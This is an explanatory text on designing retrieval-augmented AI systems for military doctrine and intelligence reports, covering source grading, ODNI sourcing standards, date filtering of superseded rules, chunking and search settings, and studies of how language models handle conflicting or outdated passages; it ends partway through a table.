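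An intelligence report mostly records claims. An officer who approves a report for the file confirms that it is genuine and accurately records what the source said, but may still doubt its claims. NATO forces commonly record such doubts with a two-part grade, often called the Admiralty code.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Other sources confirm it |
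| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | No basis for judging | 6 | No basis for judging |

Analysts grade a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its information because a good source can pass on a rumour (B4) and a poor one can report something that others confirm (E1). F and 6 mean that the analyst cannot judge reliability or credibility, so they are not the worst grades. An analyst might give F to a source who has never reported before, and software that sorted reports alphabetically by grade would wrongly rank that source below one with a record of unreliability (E).

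Suppose a truck driver tells a patrol that an enemy battalion has left a town, and an analyst grades the report D4. The report belongs in the files, because a later one may confirm it. But if the system stores only the sentence "The battalion left on Tuesday", the model has no basis for treating it differently from a claim graded A1.

### US standards for intelligence assessments

Analysts combine such reports into assessments. In the United States, they follow two directives issued in January 2015 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

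ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including possible deception and the age of the information. They must also distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, and explain how their judgements have changed since earlier assessments. The directive assigns probability ranges to words for likelihood, such as 55 to 80 percent for "likely" and 80 to 95 percent for "very likely". It treats confidence separately because confidence concerns the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

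The second, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), requires numbered endnotes that identify each source, its originator, its date and its classification. Analysts must also write a source descriptor, in the main text or the endnote, that briefly explains what affects the source's quality, such as its access, motives or bias. ICD 206 also strongly encourages a statement on the sources as a whole, covering which matter most and which conflict. A companion standard from December 2024 covers publicly and commercially available information, and its guidance extends to generative AI tools, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data AI services guidelines*.

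These directives govern finished assessments, so a battalion's own patrol reports may contain much less about their sources. There is also no settled way to check whether a model follows the directives. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, by staff from two Air Force units, lists how to verify a model's compliance with ICD 203 as a question that still needs research.

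### What a passage loses when software splits a document

Splitting a document into passages can separate analysts' judgments from the qualifications they attached. A passage may keep an endnote's superscript number while the note itself, with its warning about the source's motives, ends up in another passage. Because likelihood and confidence have to be stated in different sentences, "very likely" can be in one passage and "low confidence" in the next.

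Some copies have lost their sourcing before anyone loads them. ICD 206 tells agencies to modify the sourcing in downgraded copies, or remove it if necessary, and to remove it entirely before public release. A unit allowed to load only the downgraded copy could therefore have the judgement but little information to assess it.

Builders can reduce the loss by storing the grade, date and caveats with every passage and printing them beside its text in the prompt, because the model cannot repeat a caveat that it was not given. For the truck driver's report, the label might read "D4, second-hand, information from 3 May". The model may still leave the caveat out of its answer, or change "likely" to "expected", which has no defined range.

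### Which documents to admit

A narrow collection leaves gaps, which is one reason Ask Practical Law AI gave so many incomplete answers. A wide collection covers more but contains more contradictions, because it includes drafts, old editions and other services' manuals. One way to find gaps is to take a few hundred questions from the intended users and have a specialist look for each answer in the collection by hand. Better search software will not help with questions whose answers the specialist cannot find.

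Some material is useful to experts but could mislead other users. The Army's doctrine writers receive weekly updates from specialists who follow the war in Ukraine, and Task & Purpose reports that these updates become written reports in databases that the writers' AI tools can search. A doctrine writer treats such a report as evidence for a possible future rule, but if a platoon leader asked the same system how to cross open ground, it might present one week's observation as the Army's method. Builders can lower this risk by keeping binding rules, doctrine and observations in separate collections and showing users which collection each part of an answer came from.

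Duplicates can make a single judgement look corroborated. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) calls for tearlines, which are versions of an assessment at the lowest classification that still protects its sources. If the holdings contain both an assessment and its tearline, the model may present them as two sources that agree. Under ICD 206, analysts should cite the most original source that is fit for use. A builder can apply the same principle by linking every version to its original and counting them as one source.

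Every document also needs an owner, meaning an office that will tell the system's administrators when the document changes. If no office will do this, it is usually safer to leave the document out. Screening for deliberately false documents is a separate task.

### What to record with each passage

Engineers call the details they store alongside a text its metadata. These are the most important for military documents:

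| Detail | What it records | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The headquarters or agency responsible | The model applies another service's rule |
| Edition and change number | The exact version of the text | The answer mixes two editions |
| Effective dates | When the text is in force | An expired or future rule appears current |
| Superseded by | The text that replaced it | Software finds the old rule and has no link to the new one |
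| Scope | The units, places and equipment concerned | A local order becomes a general rule |
| Grade and caveats | The analyst's doubts | A doubtful claim becomes a fact |
| Date of information | When the source observed the events | An old sighting in a new report looks fresh |
| Classification | Who may read the text | The answer reveals a secret to a user without clearance |

An upload date shows only when someone loaded the file, and even a publication date is a poor guide to when individual facts are true. *NuggetIndex* (2026) gives the examples of a 2018 document with a fact that stays true until 2022, and a 2023 document about events in 2020.

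The search has to exclude passages classified above the user's clearance. Once a secret passage is in the prompt, the model can repeat its contents even if the system hides the citation.

Some of this information already exists in machine-readable form. ODNI publishes a technical format for source citations, designed partly to meet ICDs 203 and 206. If an assessment's citations use that format, copying them is safer than having a model infer the same details from the prose.

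### How outdated passages mislead a model

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a capable model, given both an old passage and a new one, would use the new one. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and produced 96,124 questions, each with a current answer and an outdated one. Their experiments used a sample of 10,000 questions.

Ordinary keyword search did not separate outdated documents from current ones. The top five results included an outdated document for 88 percent of questions and a current one for 87 percent. Lowering the scores of older documents cut the first figure to 50 percent, but it also cut the second to 70 percent.

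In one test, three models received the correct current passage along with six that were merely unhelpful. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave wrong or misleading answers to about 5 percent of questions. When an outdated passage replaced one of the six, that figure rose to 16 percent. For the two smaller models, it rose from around 5 percent to 21 percent. These increases occurred even though the prompt included the current date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

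The best order for the passages also varied by model. Llama 3.1 70B did best with the newest passage first, while Qwen 2.5 7B did far better with the newest last. Even when Llama 3.1 70B identified the old passage as outdated, 36 percent of its answers were wrong or misleading if it failed to identify the new one as current.

All three models are from 2024, and current ones probably handle dates better. Ouyang and colleagues also caution that the outdated documents in their test are unusually similar to the current ones, because most are earlier versions of the same articles. That similarity makes the test more relevant to military use, since successive editions of a manual are often nearly identical too.

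### Filtering by date before ranking

Similarity search has trouble telling new editions from old ones because a change in a rule may alter only one number. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a deadline moves from 30 days to 60, both versions score almost the same for similarity to a question about it.

In this invented example, a driver asks on 10 November 2026 how far apart convoy vehicles must keep on unpaved roads. The search software finds three passages and scores each for similarity to the question, where 1 would be a perfect match.

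| Passage | In force | Required distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 2019 edition | 1 March 2019 to 31 May 2025 | 50 metres | 0.83 |
| Manual, 2025 edition | From 1 June 2025 | 100 metres | 0.81 |
| Theatre order for the dust season | 1 May to 30 September 2026 | 200 metres | 0.74 |

The 2019 edition comes first, perhaps only because its wording is closer to the driver's. If the system passes the top result to the model, the model will answer 50 metres, which is wrong even though it comes from a genuine manual.

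A filter avoids this by checking dates before it compares scores. Let *t* be the date that the question concerns. The software keeps a passage only if

*start date ≤ t ≤ end date*

and then ranks whatever remains by similarity. For 10 November 2026, only the 2025 edition passes, so the answer is 100 metres. If an investigator asks which distance applied to an accident on 3 April 2023, the same filter selects the 2019 edition. Most questions contain no date, in which case the system can assume today's and tell the user that it has done so.

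Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested a filter of this kind on 312 questions about German statutes. Their software took a date from the question, discarded every version of a paragraph not in force on that date, and searched the rest. On questions about recent amendments, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the right outcome 24 percent of the time without search, 63 percent with web search, and 87 percent with the filter and a similarity search. When the researchers removed the filter for some of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially, though they give no figure. Even with the filter, Sonnet's legal reasoning earned full marks on only 51 percent of the same questions.

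*TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of amended rules, had a less favourable result. It generated 12,000 questions in Korean about laws, university regulations, company policies and terms of service, along with successive versions of each rule. It scored retrieval from 0 to 1 by how near the top of the first five results the right documents appeared. Plain keyword search scored 0.21. Adding a filter that applied simple rules to effective dates lowered the score to 0.17, while a filter given the correct dates raised it to 0.33.

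The most likely explanation is the quality of the dates. Prior and colleagues used a database that recorded when each version of a statute came into force. If a passage's date is wrong, a filter can exclude the only right answer, and the model never receives it. Nam and colleagues' own method, which scored 0.28, doesn't exclude passages but lowers their rank as their dates move further from the date in the question. A strict filter therefore suits orders and manuals whose dates come from the issuer. For documents with uncertain dates, it's safer to lower their rank and ask someone to find the right date.

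Simply favouring newer documents is a poor substitute for either method. One technique tested in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) multiplies a document's relevance score by

*2^(−(age in days / 365)²)*

A document one year old keeps half its score, and a document three years old keeps 1/512 of it. This would rank a three-year-old safety regulation far too low even if it is still in force, though it may suit news. Undated documents get the average weight of the dated ones, so an undated fragment could easily outrank the regulation. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) adds that sorting by date can make results less relevant, and that a model told to favour recent statements can still choose the wrong one.

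### Partial changes and local supplements

A change to a manual often replaces one paragraph and leaves the rest in force. If an administrator marks the whole manual as superseded, the filter removes hundreds of valid paragraphs. If the administrator marks nothing, the filter keeps the outdated paragraph. The dates therefore need to apply to individual paragraphs.

Changes can also build on one another. In a construction example from *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026), an engineer asks which grade of concrete to use for an underground station. The answer depends on a chain of deletions and replacements across documents from 2020, 2022 and 2024. The correct grade is 40, although retaining walls not attached to the station may stay at Grade 30. A similarity search returns text from all three documents without showing which one prevails.

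One solution is to merge every change into a single current text, but this can hide when each rule began. ODNI's published copy of ICD 203 has two amendments at the front, followed by the directive with the changes already included. One amendment requires annual training for analysts, yet the signature at the end of the directive is still dated 2 January 2015. Software that used the signature date would wrongly date the training requirement to 2015. Text extraction gives the other amendment's date as 21 January 2022, but that must be wrong because the amendment refers to a memorandum from August of that year. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* gives June 2023 as the latest approval of the directive.

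Merged texts may also lack official authority. Prior and colleagues had to use a private website's unofficial versions of German statutes because Germany has no official machine-readable database of past consolidated texts. An army that merges its own changes needs someone to approve the result, since no commander signed that exact text.

Metadata for local supplements must include more than dates. If the driver in the convoy example had asked on 15 July 2026, during the dust season, both the manual's 2025 edition and the theatre order would have passed the filter, and the manual would have ranked first, scoring 0.81 to the order's 0.74. The system would have answered 100 metres, although the driver's theatre required 200. To prevent this, the metadata must show where the order applies and that it overrides that paragraph of the manual. The software can then fetch the order whenever it retrieves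 the paragraph, if it has the driver's location. Other supplements add a condition without replacing the rule, so the model needs both texts.

A replaced rule can still apply to some people. Nam and colleagues give the example of a university where students who enrolled before 2021 still follow the old graduation requirements. An army might also let units inspect older vehicles under the earlier rules. Labeling a paragraph of those rules only as "superseded" would exclude text that the units still need.

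### When to remove a document

The safest way to handle most old editions is to exclude them from ordinary searches but keep them for questions about the past. *VersionRAG* (2025) distinguishes questions about the content of a particular version, about which versions exist, and about what changed between them. A system with only current editions can answer few questions of the last two kinds. According to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings*, the VersionRAG system answered 90 percent of questions about versioned documents correctly, compared with 58 percent for plain RAG.

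Investigators and lawyers need old rules because they judge conduct by the rules in force at the time. In one of Prior and colleagues' questions, a German police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful, but a change to the law that August would have made it lawful. A system that held only the current statute would probably produce the wrong answer. Intelligence analysts also need old assessments, since ICD 203 requires them to explain how their judgements have changed. An archive can keep old documents without confusion if it labels them. For example, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists a 2021 intelligence directive with separate links to its 2015 and 2007 versions.

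Intelligence reports are rarely formally replaced by newer ones, but they lose value at a rate that depends on the subject. A report of a tank company's position may be useless within hours, while a measurement of a river's width may hold for years. Administrators can set a review date for each type of report, after which the system either leaves the report out of answers about the present or states its age prominently. A sudden event can still make a report wrong before its review date, as the April flood did to the bridge rating.

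Administrators should completely remove some documents, including forgeries, files that the network is not cleared to hold, and reports that the originating agency has recalled. They also need to remove the documents' passages from the search index, which may still contain them after the files are deleted. If users have saved summaries based on a recalled report, administrators need to find and remove those too, or the system may retrieve the same claims from the summaries.

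## Retrieving the right passage

Even if every document in the holdings is current, the model can draw only on the few passages that the search software puts in its prompt. Builders influence this selection through a handful of settings, each of which involves a trade-off.

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) published the settings of a system they built for the Brazilian Air Force. It runs without an internet connection and helps image analysts use a doctrine manual to identify radars, antennas and command posts. The system splits the manual into overlapping passages and finds 20 candidates for each question. A second model, the re-ranker, scores the candidates again, and at most five go into the prompt.

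| Setting | Value | Cost of a lower value | Cost of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage length | 1,024 tokens | Rules lose their context | One passage mixes several topics |
| Overlap | 128 tokens | Splitting separates more rules from their conditions | The index fills with near-duplicates |
| Candidates | 20 | The re-ranker never receives some of the right passages | Answers take longer |
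| Minimum score | 0.1 | More irrelevant text reaches the model | Software discards exceptions and definitions |
| Passages kept | 5 | Questions that need many passages get partial answers | The prompt contains more distracting text |

Dantas and colleagues chose the passage length and overlap by testing, but they did not publish a comparison of settings or a measure of how often the five retrieved passages included the right one. The system scored 8 out of 10 on a doctrine test, but it is unclear from that score whether the two errors came from the search or the model.

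### Passage length and overlap

A passage of 1,024 tokens is about 770 words of English. If consecutive passages overlap by 128 tokens, a new one starts every 896 tokens. A manual of 100,000 tokens would produce 112 passages, and the five that reach the model would contain about 5 percent of the text.

Dantas and colleagues write that these settings keep paragraphs and tables from being cut, but the overlap guarantees this only for text of up to about 128 tokens, or 100 words. If a rule and its exception take up 300 tokens together and the software splits the text purely by counting tokens, the chance that no passage contains both in full is 19 percent. The chance would be 29 percent without any overlap, and 100 percent with passages of 256 tokens. Most manuals have headings and paragraph numbers, and splitting at these avoids many of the cuts.

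Long passages can also be hard to retrieve, because an embedding has the same length however much text it represents. If a page describes antennas and has one sentence on generators, its embedding will mostly reflect antennas, and the system may not retrieve the page for a question about generators.

### An early government trial

In August 2024 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government, published one of the earlier government trials of these settings. In *Talk to the NDAA*, Garrison, Fisher and Berge (2024) used the Senate's draft of the 2024 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets US defence policy and authorises military spending, as the source text. They put eight questions to GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7b, varying the passage length across four values from 128 to 1,024 tokens and the number of passages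 kept from two to seven. GPT-4 then judged whether each answer was relevant to the question and faithful to the retrieved text.

Answers were more often relevant with passages of 128 or 256 tokens than with longer ones. The number of passages made no clear difference, and the choice of model and question mattered more than either setting. The evidence for short passages is weak, because the embedding model accepted only 256 words and probably ignored the end of longer passages, and because GPT-4 was judging its own answers. It gave a failing grade to one answer that correctly said the text did not rank the studies the question asked about.

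The trial is more useful for its near misses, where the search returned passages on a related but wrong topic. One question concerned artificial intelligence in the Coast Guard, which the draft does not mention. The search returned passages on AI in shipyards and on the Defense Department's AI strategy, although the Coast Guard is not part of that department. Some of GPT-4's answers connected these plans to the Coast Guard anyway. A question about amphibious vehicles produced the closest match in the trial, but the retrieved passages were often about amphibious ships.

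### Keyword search and embeddings

Keyword search scores a passage by how many of the question's words it contains. The standard method, BM25, gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 10,000 passages, a word found in 10 of them has a weight of about 6.9, while a word found in 5,000 has a weight of about 0.7. BM25 is therefore very good at finding a radar's designation or a paragraph number. It fails when the question and the passage use different words, for example if an analyst asks about a "dish" and the manual uses only "reflector".

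The Brazilian system uses embeddings for its first search. Its embedding model turns the question and each passage into vectors of 1,024 numbers, and software compares them by cosine similarity:

*cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)*

Here *q · p* is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |*q*| and |*p*| are the lengths of the vectors. For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A score of 1 means that the vectors point in exactly the same direction. "Dish" and "reflector" can match because the embedding model has learned that they appear in similar contexts. But a question about one radar can also match a passage about another radar with a similar description.

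Embedding search doesn't always outperform older keyword methods such as BM25. Mala, Gezici and Giannotti, in *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared search methods on about 90,000 questions that each needed two Wikipedia paragraphs. BM25 scored 0.36 and the best of three embedding models scored 0.29, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing the right paragraphs near the top of ten results.

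Many systems run both searches and merge the results. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the original scores and uses only each passage's rank in each list:

*score = 1 / (c + keyword rank) + 1 / (c + embedding rank)*

The constant *c* is often 60. Suppose a passage with the exact radar designation ranks first in the keyword list but does not appear in the embedding list. It scores 1/61, or 0.016. A passage that ranks 20th in both lists scores 2/80, or 0.025, and so is placed above it. Merging therefore favours passages that rank moderately well in both lists, which is a disadvantage when the user has typed an exact designation. Builders can give the keyword list more weight for such questions.

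### Re-ranking, the threshold and the number kept

The Brazilian re-ranker is a cross-encoder, a model that reads the question and one passage together and produces a relevance score. An embedding model processes each passage before anyone asks a question, whereas a cross-encoder can compare the question's words directly with the passage's. This makes it more accurate but slower, because it must run once for every candidate. A system with only 112 passages could re-rank them all. With 100,000 passages that would take too long, and re-ranking only the top 20 would miss a correct passage that the first search ranked 21st.

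Software then discards any candidate that scores below 0.1. This threshold applies only to this re-ranker, so a builder who changes the re-ranker has to find a new threshold using questions with known answers. A threshold cannot catch every near miss because, as in the amphibious ships example, a passage on the wrong subject can score higher for one question than the right passage scores for another.

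Dantas and colleagues keep only five passages because models can overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. Duplicates can waste some of the five places. The software removes passages with identical text, but it keeps two editions that differ by one digit unless the system also filters by date.

### Measuring recall

The usual measure of a search is recall at *k*, the share of the needed passages that appear among the first *k* results:

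*recall at k = needed passages in the first k results / all needed passages*

To calculate it, a specialist first has to mark which passages each test question needs. Here are three invented questions:

| Question | Passages needed | Ranks in the search results | Recall at 5 | Recall at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 1, 14 | 50% | 100% |
| C | 4 | 2, 5, 9, 31 | 50% | 75% |
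| Average | | | 67% | 92% |

Recall at 20 limits every later step in the Brazilian design. A re-ranker could move question B's second passage from 14th place into the top five, but it could not recover question C's fourth passage, which was not among the 20 retrieved.

The average can also be high when results are incomplete. At 20 candidates it is 92 percent, but retrieval finds every needed passage for only two of the three questions. For rules with exceptions, the share of questions with a complete set of passages is more useful than the average.

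### A rule retrieved without its exception

In another invented example, a pilot asks whether crews may refuel helicopters with the engines running at a certain forward refuelling point. The point is 200 metres from an ammunition store. Two paragraphs of the manual apply:

- **4-12:** Crews may refuel helicopters with the engines running at forward refuelling points if a fire team is present.
- **4-47:** Paragraph 4-12 does not apply within 300 metres of stored ammunition.

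Paragraph 4-47 does not mention helicopters, fuel or engines, and the text around it is about storing ammunition. The first search ranks the passage containing 4-12 in first place and the one containing 4-47 in 27th. The re-ranker receives only the top 20 passages and keeps five, all about refuelling. The model answers, "Yes, if a fire team is present", and cites 4-12.

The answer is grounded, but it is wrong for this refuelling point. A pilot who checks the citation will find exactly the rule the model reported. A better language model would probably give the same answer, since its prompt contains no sign of an exception.

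Raising the number of candidates to 30 would bring in 4-47, but the re-ranker might still score it below 0.1 because it looks unrelated to refuelling. A more dependable solution is to use the manual's cross-references, so that whenever software retrieves 4-12, it also fetches every paragraph that cites it. This will miss an exception that begins "notwithstanding the above". In another method, a model writes a short note on where each passage belongs in the collection, and software indexes the note with the passage. *DCD* (Kovalskii, Belov and colleagues, 2026) tests this method, among others, against its own design. If the note for 4-47 mentioned refuelling points, the search would be more likely to find it.

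### Definitions, acronyms, tables and diagrams

Sometimes the right passage contains only a reference to the answer. Section 2203 of the draft that Garrison and colleagues used authorises money for Navy construction "as specified in the funding table in section 4601". A search can find section 2203 without retrieving the amount. Definitions in doctrine cause the same problem. If a rule restricts movement "at night" and another publication defines when night begins, the model may use the everyday meaning. A builder can reduce this risk by attaching the official definition to every passage that uses a defined term.

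Acronyms cause a similar problem because many have several meanings. In US military use, COP can stand for "common operational picture", a shared display of the situation, or "combat outpost". A keyword search for "COP security" returns documents about both, and an embedding model has little context for choosing between them. Mala and colleagues tried adding synonyms from a general dictionary and found only marginal gains, partly because words have several meanings and the dictionary lacked specialist terms. An official glossary would work better, though the system may still need to ask the user which meaning applies.

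Tables and diagrams must be converted to text before a text search can find them. The Brazilian system uses character recognition to read the labels in each figure and a small vision model to write a caption describing the equipment and its connections. It stores both with the surrounding text. However, the Air Force approved the diagram but not the caption, which may never have been checked. If the caption connects a cable to the wrong cabin, an answer can repeat the mistake and cite the manual. Splitting a table across passages can separate a row of frequencies from its column headings, which makes the row hard to interpret. Repeating the headings with every row helps, as does showing the user the original page.

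### Similar but irrelevant passages

Keeping 50 passages instead of five can reduce accuracy because of the extra text. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, outdated passages misled the models even when the right passage was also in the prompt, and the models in Kim and colleagues' medical study struggled to pick out the useful passages. Neither study reports how often these problems occur with military documents.

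A model can also confuse relevant passages with one another. In the trial by Garrison and colleagues, Mistral-7b was given passages about one scheme for graduates who leave service to play professional sport and another for foreign students in officer training. It merged them into a single programme for foreign students who play sport, and GPT-4 still rated the answer faithful to the retrieved text.

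According to research summarised in *With Argus Eyes* (2026), embedding searches return more false matches as the index grows, and they get worse faster than keyword searches do.

One remedy is to have a model grade each passage and remove the irrelevant ones before the answer is generated. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) includes this step but reports gains only for the whole system. Kovalskii and colleagues, at the company red mad robot, instead have a model choose a subject area and then a collection before the search begins. This keeps out passages from other subjects, but if the model chooses the wrong area, the search will miss the right passage.

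### The limits of one vector per passage

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, showed that a search with one vector per document cannot return every possible combination of documents. Suppose there are *n* documents and each question should return *k* of them. Let *d* be the number of numbers in each vector, and require every right document to score at least 2*γ* higher than every wrong one. Then

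*d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* documents from *n*. Each combination needs its own question vector, these vectors must lie at least 2*γ* apart, and a space of *d* dimensions has room for only so many.

With *γ* at 0.1, returning any 1,000 of a million documents requires at least 3,296 numbers per vector. Returning any five of 10,000 documents requires at least 18, and the Brazilian system uses 1,024. Real models need more than these minimums, but the formula gives no reason to think that a library of manuals is too large.

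In a practical test, Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short profiles of people and their tastes and asked questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to find 20 percent of the right answers even in their top 100 results, while BM25 found nearly all of them. But when the researchers replaced key words with synonyms in a 46-profile version, BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent, compared with 39 percent for one of the embedding models.

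Later papers dispute that vector size is the main cause. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved that the size needed for good separation grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, calculated near-ideal question vectors for 20 datasets. On nearly all the datasets, these question vectors could achieve at least 95 percent recall with the existing document vectors. Real embedding models rarely exceeded 50 percent, mainly because they encoded the questions poorly.

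Training on similar questions may not solve this. One model that Wikum and colleagues trained on the profile test learned its training questions perfectly but reached only 7 percent recall on new ones. However, *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such training closed much of the gap.

Multi-vector search looks more promising. It stores a vector for each token and matches each part of the question to the most similar part of the passage. Wikum and colleagues' multi-vector model reached 99.8 percent recall on new profile questions. Agarwal and colleagues tested shopping queries with several conditions, which resemble a request for recovery vehicles that can tow a tank and fit in either of two aircraft. After training, multi-vector models did about twice as well as single-vector ones. Multi-vector search takes more storage, since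 a passage of 1,024 tokens may need about 1,000 vectors instead of one. For a manual full of exact designations, adding keyword search is a first step that needs less storage.

### Reading whole manuals and searching in steps

Some commercial models now accept prompts of about a million tokens, enough for ten manuals of 100,000 tokens each. If the user knows which manual contains the answer and the network can run such a model, the system can skip retrieval and put the whole manual in the prompt. Weller and colleagues tried this on a small scale by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles at once, and it answered all 1,000 questions correctly. In the refuelling example, the model would receive both 4-12 and 4-47.

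The model could still overlook 4-47 among hundreds of pages, or misreport it. A long prompt also doesn't help if the definition is in a manual that nobody loaded, and thousands of documents will not fit in one. Long prompts are also slow to process on small offline machines. The Brazilian system, which ran on a laptop-class graphics card, took about two minutes to answer each question with a justification, using no more than five passages. In the trial by Garrison and colleagues, which ran Mistral-7b without a graphics processor, answers took more than 15 times as long with the most retrieved text as with the least.

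Agentic search suits large document collections better. The model runs a search, reads the results, and then searches again or opens a document in full. After finding 4-12, it could search for other paragraphs that cite it and find the exception. Agentic search still depends on the same index as the single fixed search. If a question needs three documents and each search has a 90 percent chance of finding the right one, the chance of finding all three is about 73 percent unless the model retries failed searches. The model also has to keep searching when the first result looks complete, as 4-12 does. A builder can require a search for exceptions before every answer about what troops may do, though this slows the reply.

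## When the passages contradict the model's training or do not contain the answer

Even with the right passage in its prompt, a model can answer from its training instead. Suppose the driver in the convoy example asks again how far apart vehicles must keep on unpaved roads, and the search returns the manual's 2025 edition, which requires 100 metres. If the model's training text included the 2019 edition, the model may still give that edition's figure of 50 metres. A disagreement between a retrieved passage and the model's parametric knowledge, or between two retrieved passages, is called a knowledge conflict.

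The passages may also contain no distance at all. The system should then abstain, but the model can nearly always produce a plausible figure from its weights.

### Early experiments with altered passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model had answered correctly from a genuine passage, replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another name, date or number, and asked again. One edited passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

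They measured this behaviour with a memorization ratio:

*M = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)*

A model that always follows the edited passage has a ratio of 0. The researchers tested versions of Google's T5 model that they had trained to answer questions from a passage. On questions whose answers had appeared in that training, the ratio rose from under 15 percent for a version with 60 million weights to at least 50 percent for one with 11 billion. The larger models had evidently memorised more, and they gave memorised answers more often.

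The edits also produced answers that matched neither version. Even when the researchers replaced a name with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", the model gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15 percent of the time. Strict scoring accounts for part of this. Intelligence reports often use both a NATO name and a national designation for the same weapon.

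Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that crude edits had made the passages easy to disregard. Swapping one name can produce a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. They asked eight models to answer questions without source passages and to give supporting background, then had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting a different answer. They kept only cases where a separate program confirmed that each passage supported its answer.

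The models mostly kept their own answers when the passages had names swapped. When given only two coherent invented passages, GPT-4 kept its own answer in only 9 percent of the cases where it gave either that answer or the passages' answer, and ChatGPT did so in 4 percent. A military library is much closer to the second situation, because an outdated manual is as coherent as a current one and the model has no reason to discount it based on style.

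### False passages against correct memory

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested cases in which the passage was wrong and cases in which the model's memory was wrong. They wrote 1,294 questions from pages on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, then altered the answer in each page by amounts ranging from slight to absurd. On most subjects, the altered numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The table covers the cases in which either the passage or the model's memory was right, but not both.

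| Model | Followed a false passage over its own right answer | Kept its own wrong answer over a true passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |

The right-hand column is encouraging for a builder who wants the model to follow the documents. True passages raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 47 to 94 percent. But the models that benefited so much from true passages also repeated many false ones, even when they could answer correctly without them.

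All six models are now old, so their rates should not be applied to current ones. The test also contained far more false passages than a real library would. The differences between models are more useful, because they show that a buyer cannot infer from a model's general ability how often it will follow a false passage. GPT-4o topped a popular ranking of chatbots at the time, yet it followed false passages almost twice as often as Claude Opus.

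On news questions, GPT-4o was right only 9 percent of the time without a passage and 97 percent of the time with a true one. Every model similarly lacks knowledge of the recent events that intelligence reports describe, so it will rarely reject a true report but also has no way to detect a false one.

### What decides which side wins

A model is less likely to follow a passage when it is more confident in the answer it would give without one. Wu and colleagues estimated this confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in the model's closed-book answer. For every increase of 10 percentage points in probability, models followed the passage 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. Xie and colleagues found a related pattern when they gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its own answer and one supporting a different answer. GPT-4 chose its own answer about 80 percent of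 the time on the most popular subjects, which had probably appeared most often in its training. A model may therefore be harder to correct about a recent change to a famous rule than about a change to an obscure one.

Implausible passages have less influence on a model's answer. One ClashEval question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which the reference page gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the page and 30 mg with it. When the page was changed to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg, but when it was changed to 3, 12 or 300 mg, the model returned to its original wrong answer of 20 mg. A model that rejects an implausible figure may therefore still give a wrong one.

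This resistance can be harmful in intelligence work, where the most valuable report may be the least expected. If a patrol reports that tanks have crossed a river that every older document describes as impassable, the model may favour the older account because of its training.

Instructions also affect how closely a model follows the passages. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a strict prompt that told it to use only the supplied text, and a loose one that invited it to use its own judgement. The model followed the passages more closely under the strict prompt, whether they were true or false.

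The model's answer also depends on how many passages support each side. Xie and colleagues varied the number of passages supporting the model's closed-book answer and the number supporting the alternative. The last two columns give the share of answers, excluding "uncertain", that matched the closed-book answer on questions about people, places and works.

| Passages for the model's answer | Passages against it | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
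|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9% | 4% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 30% |
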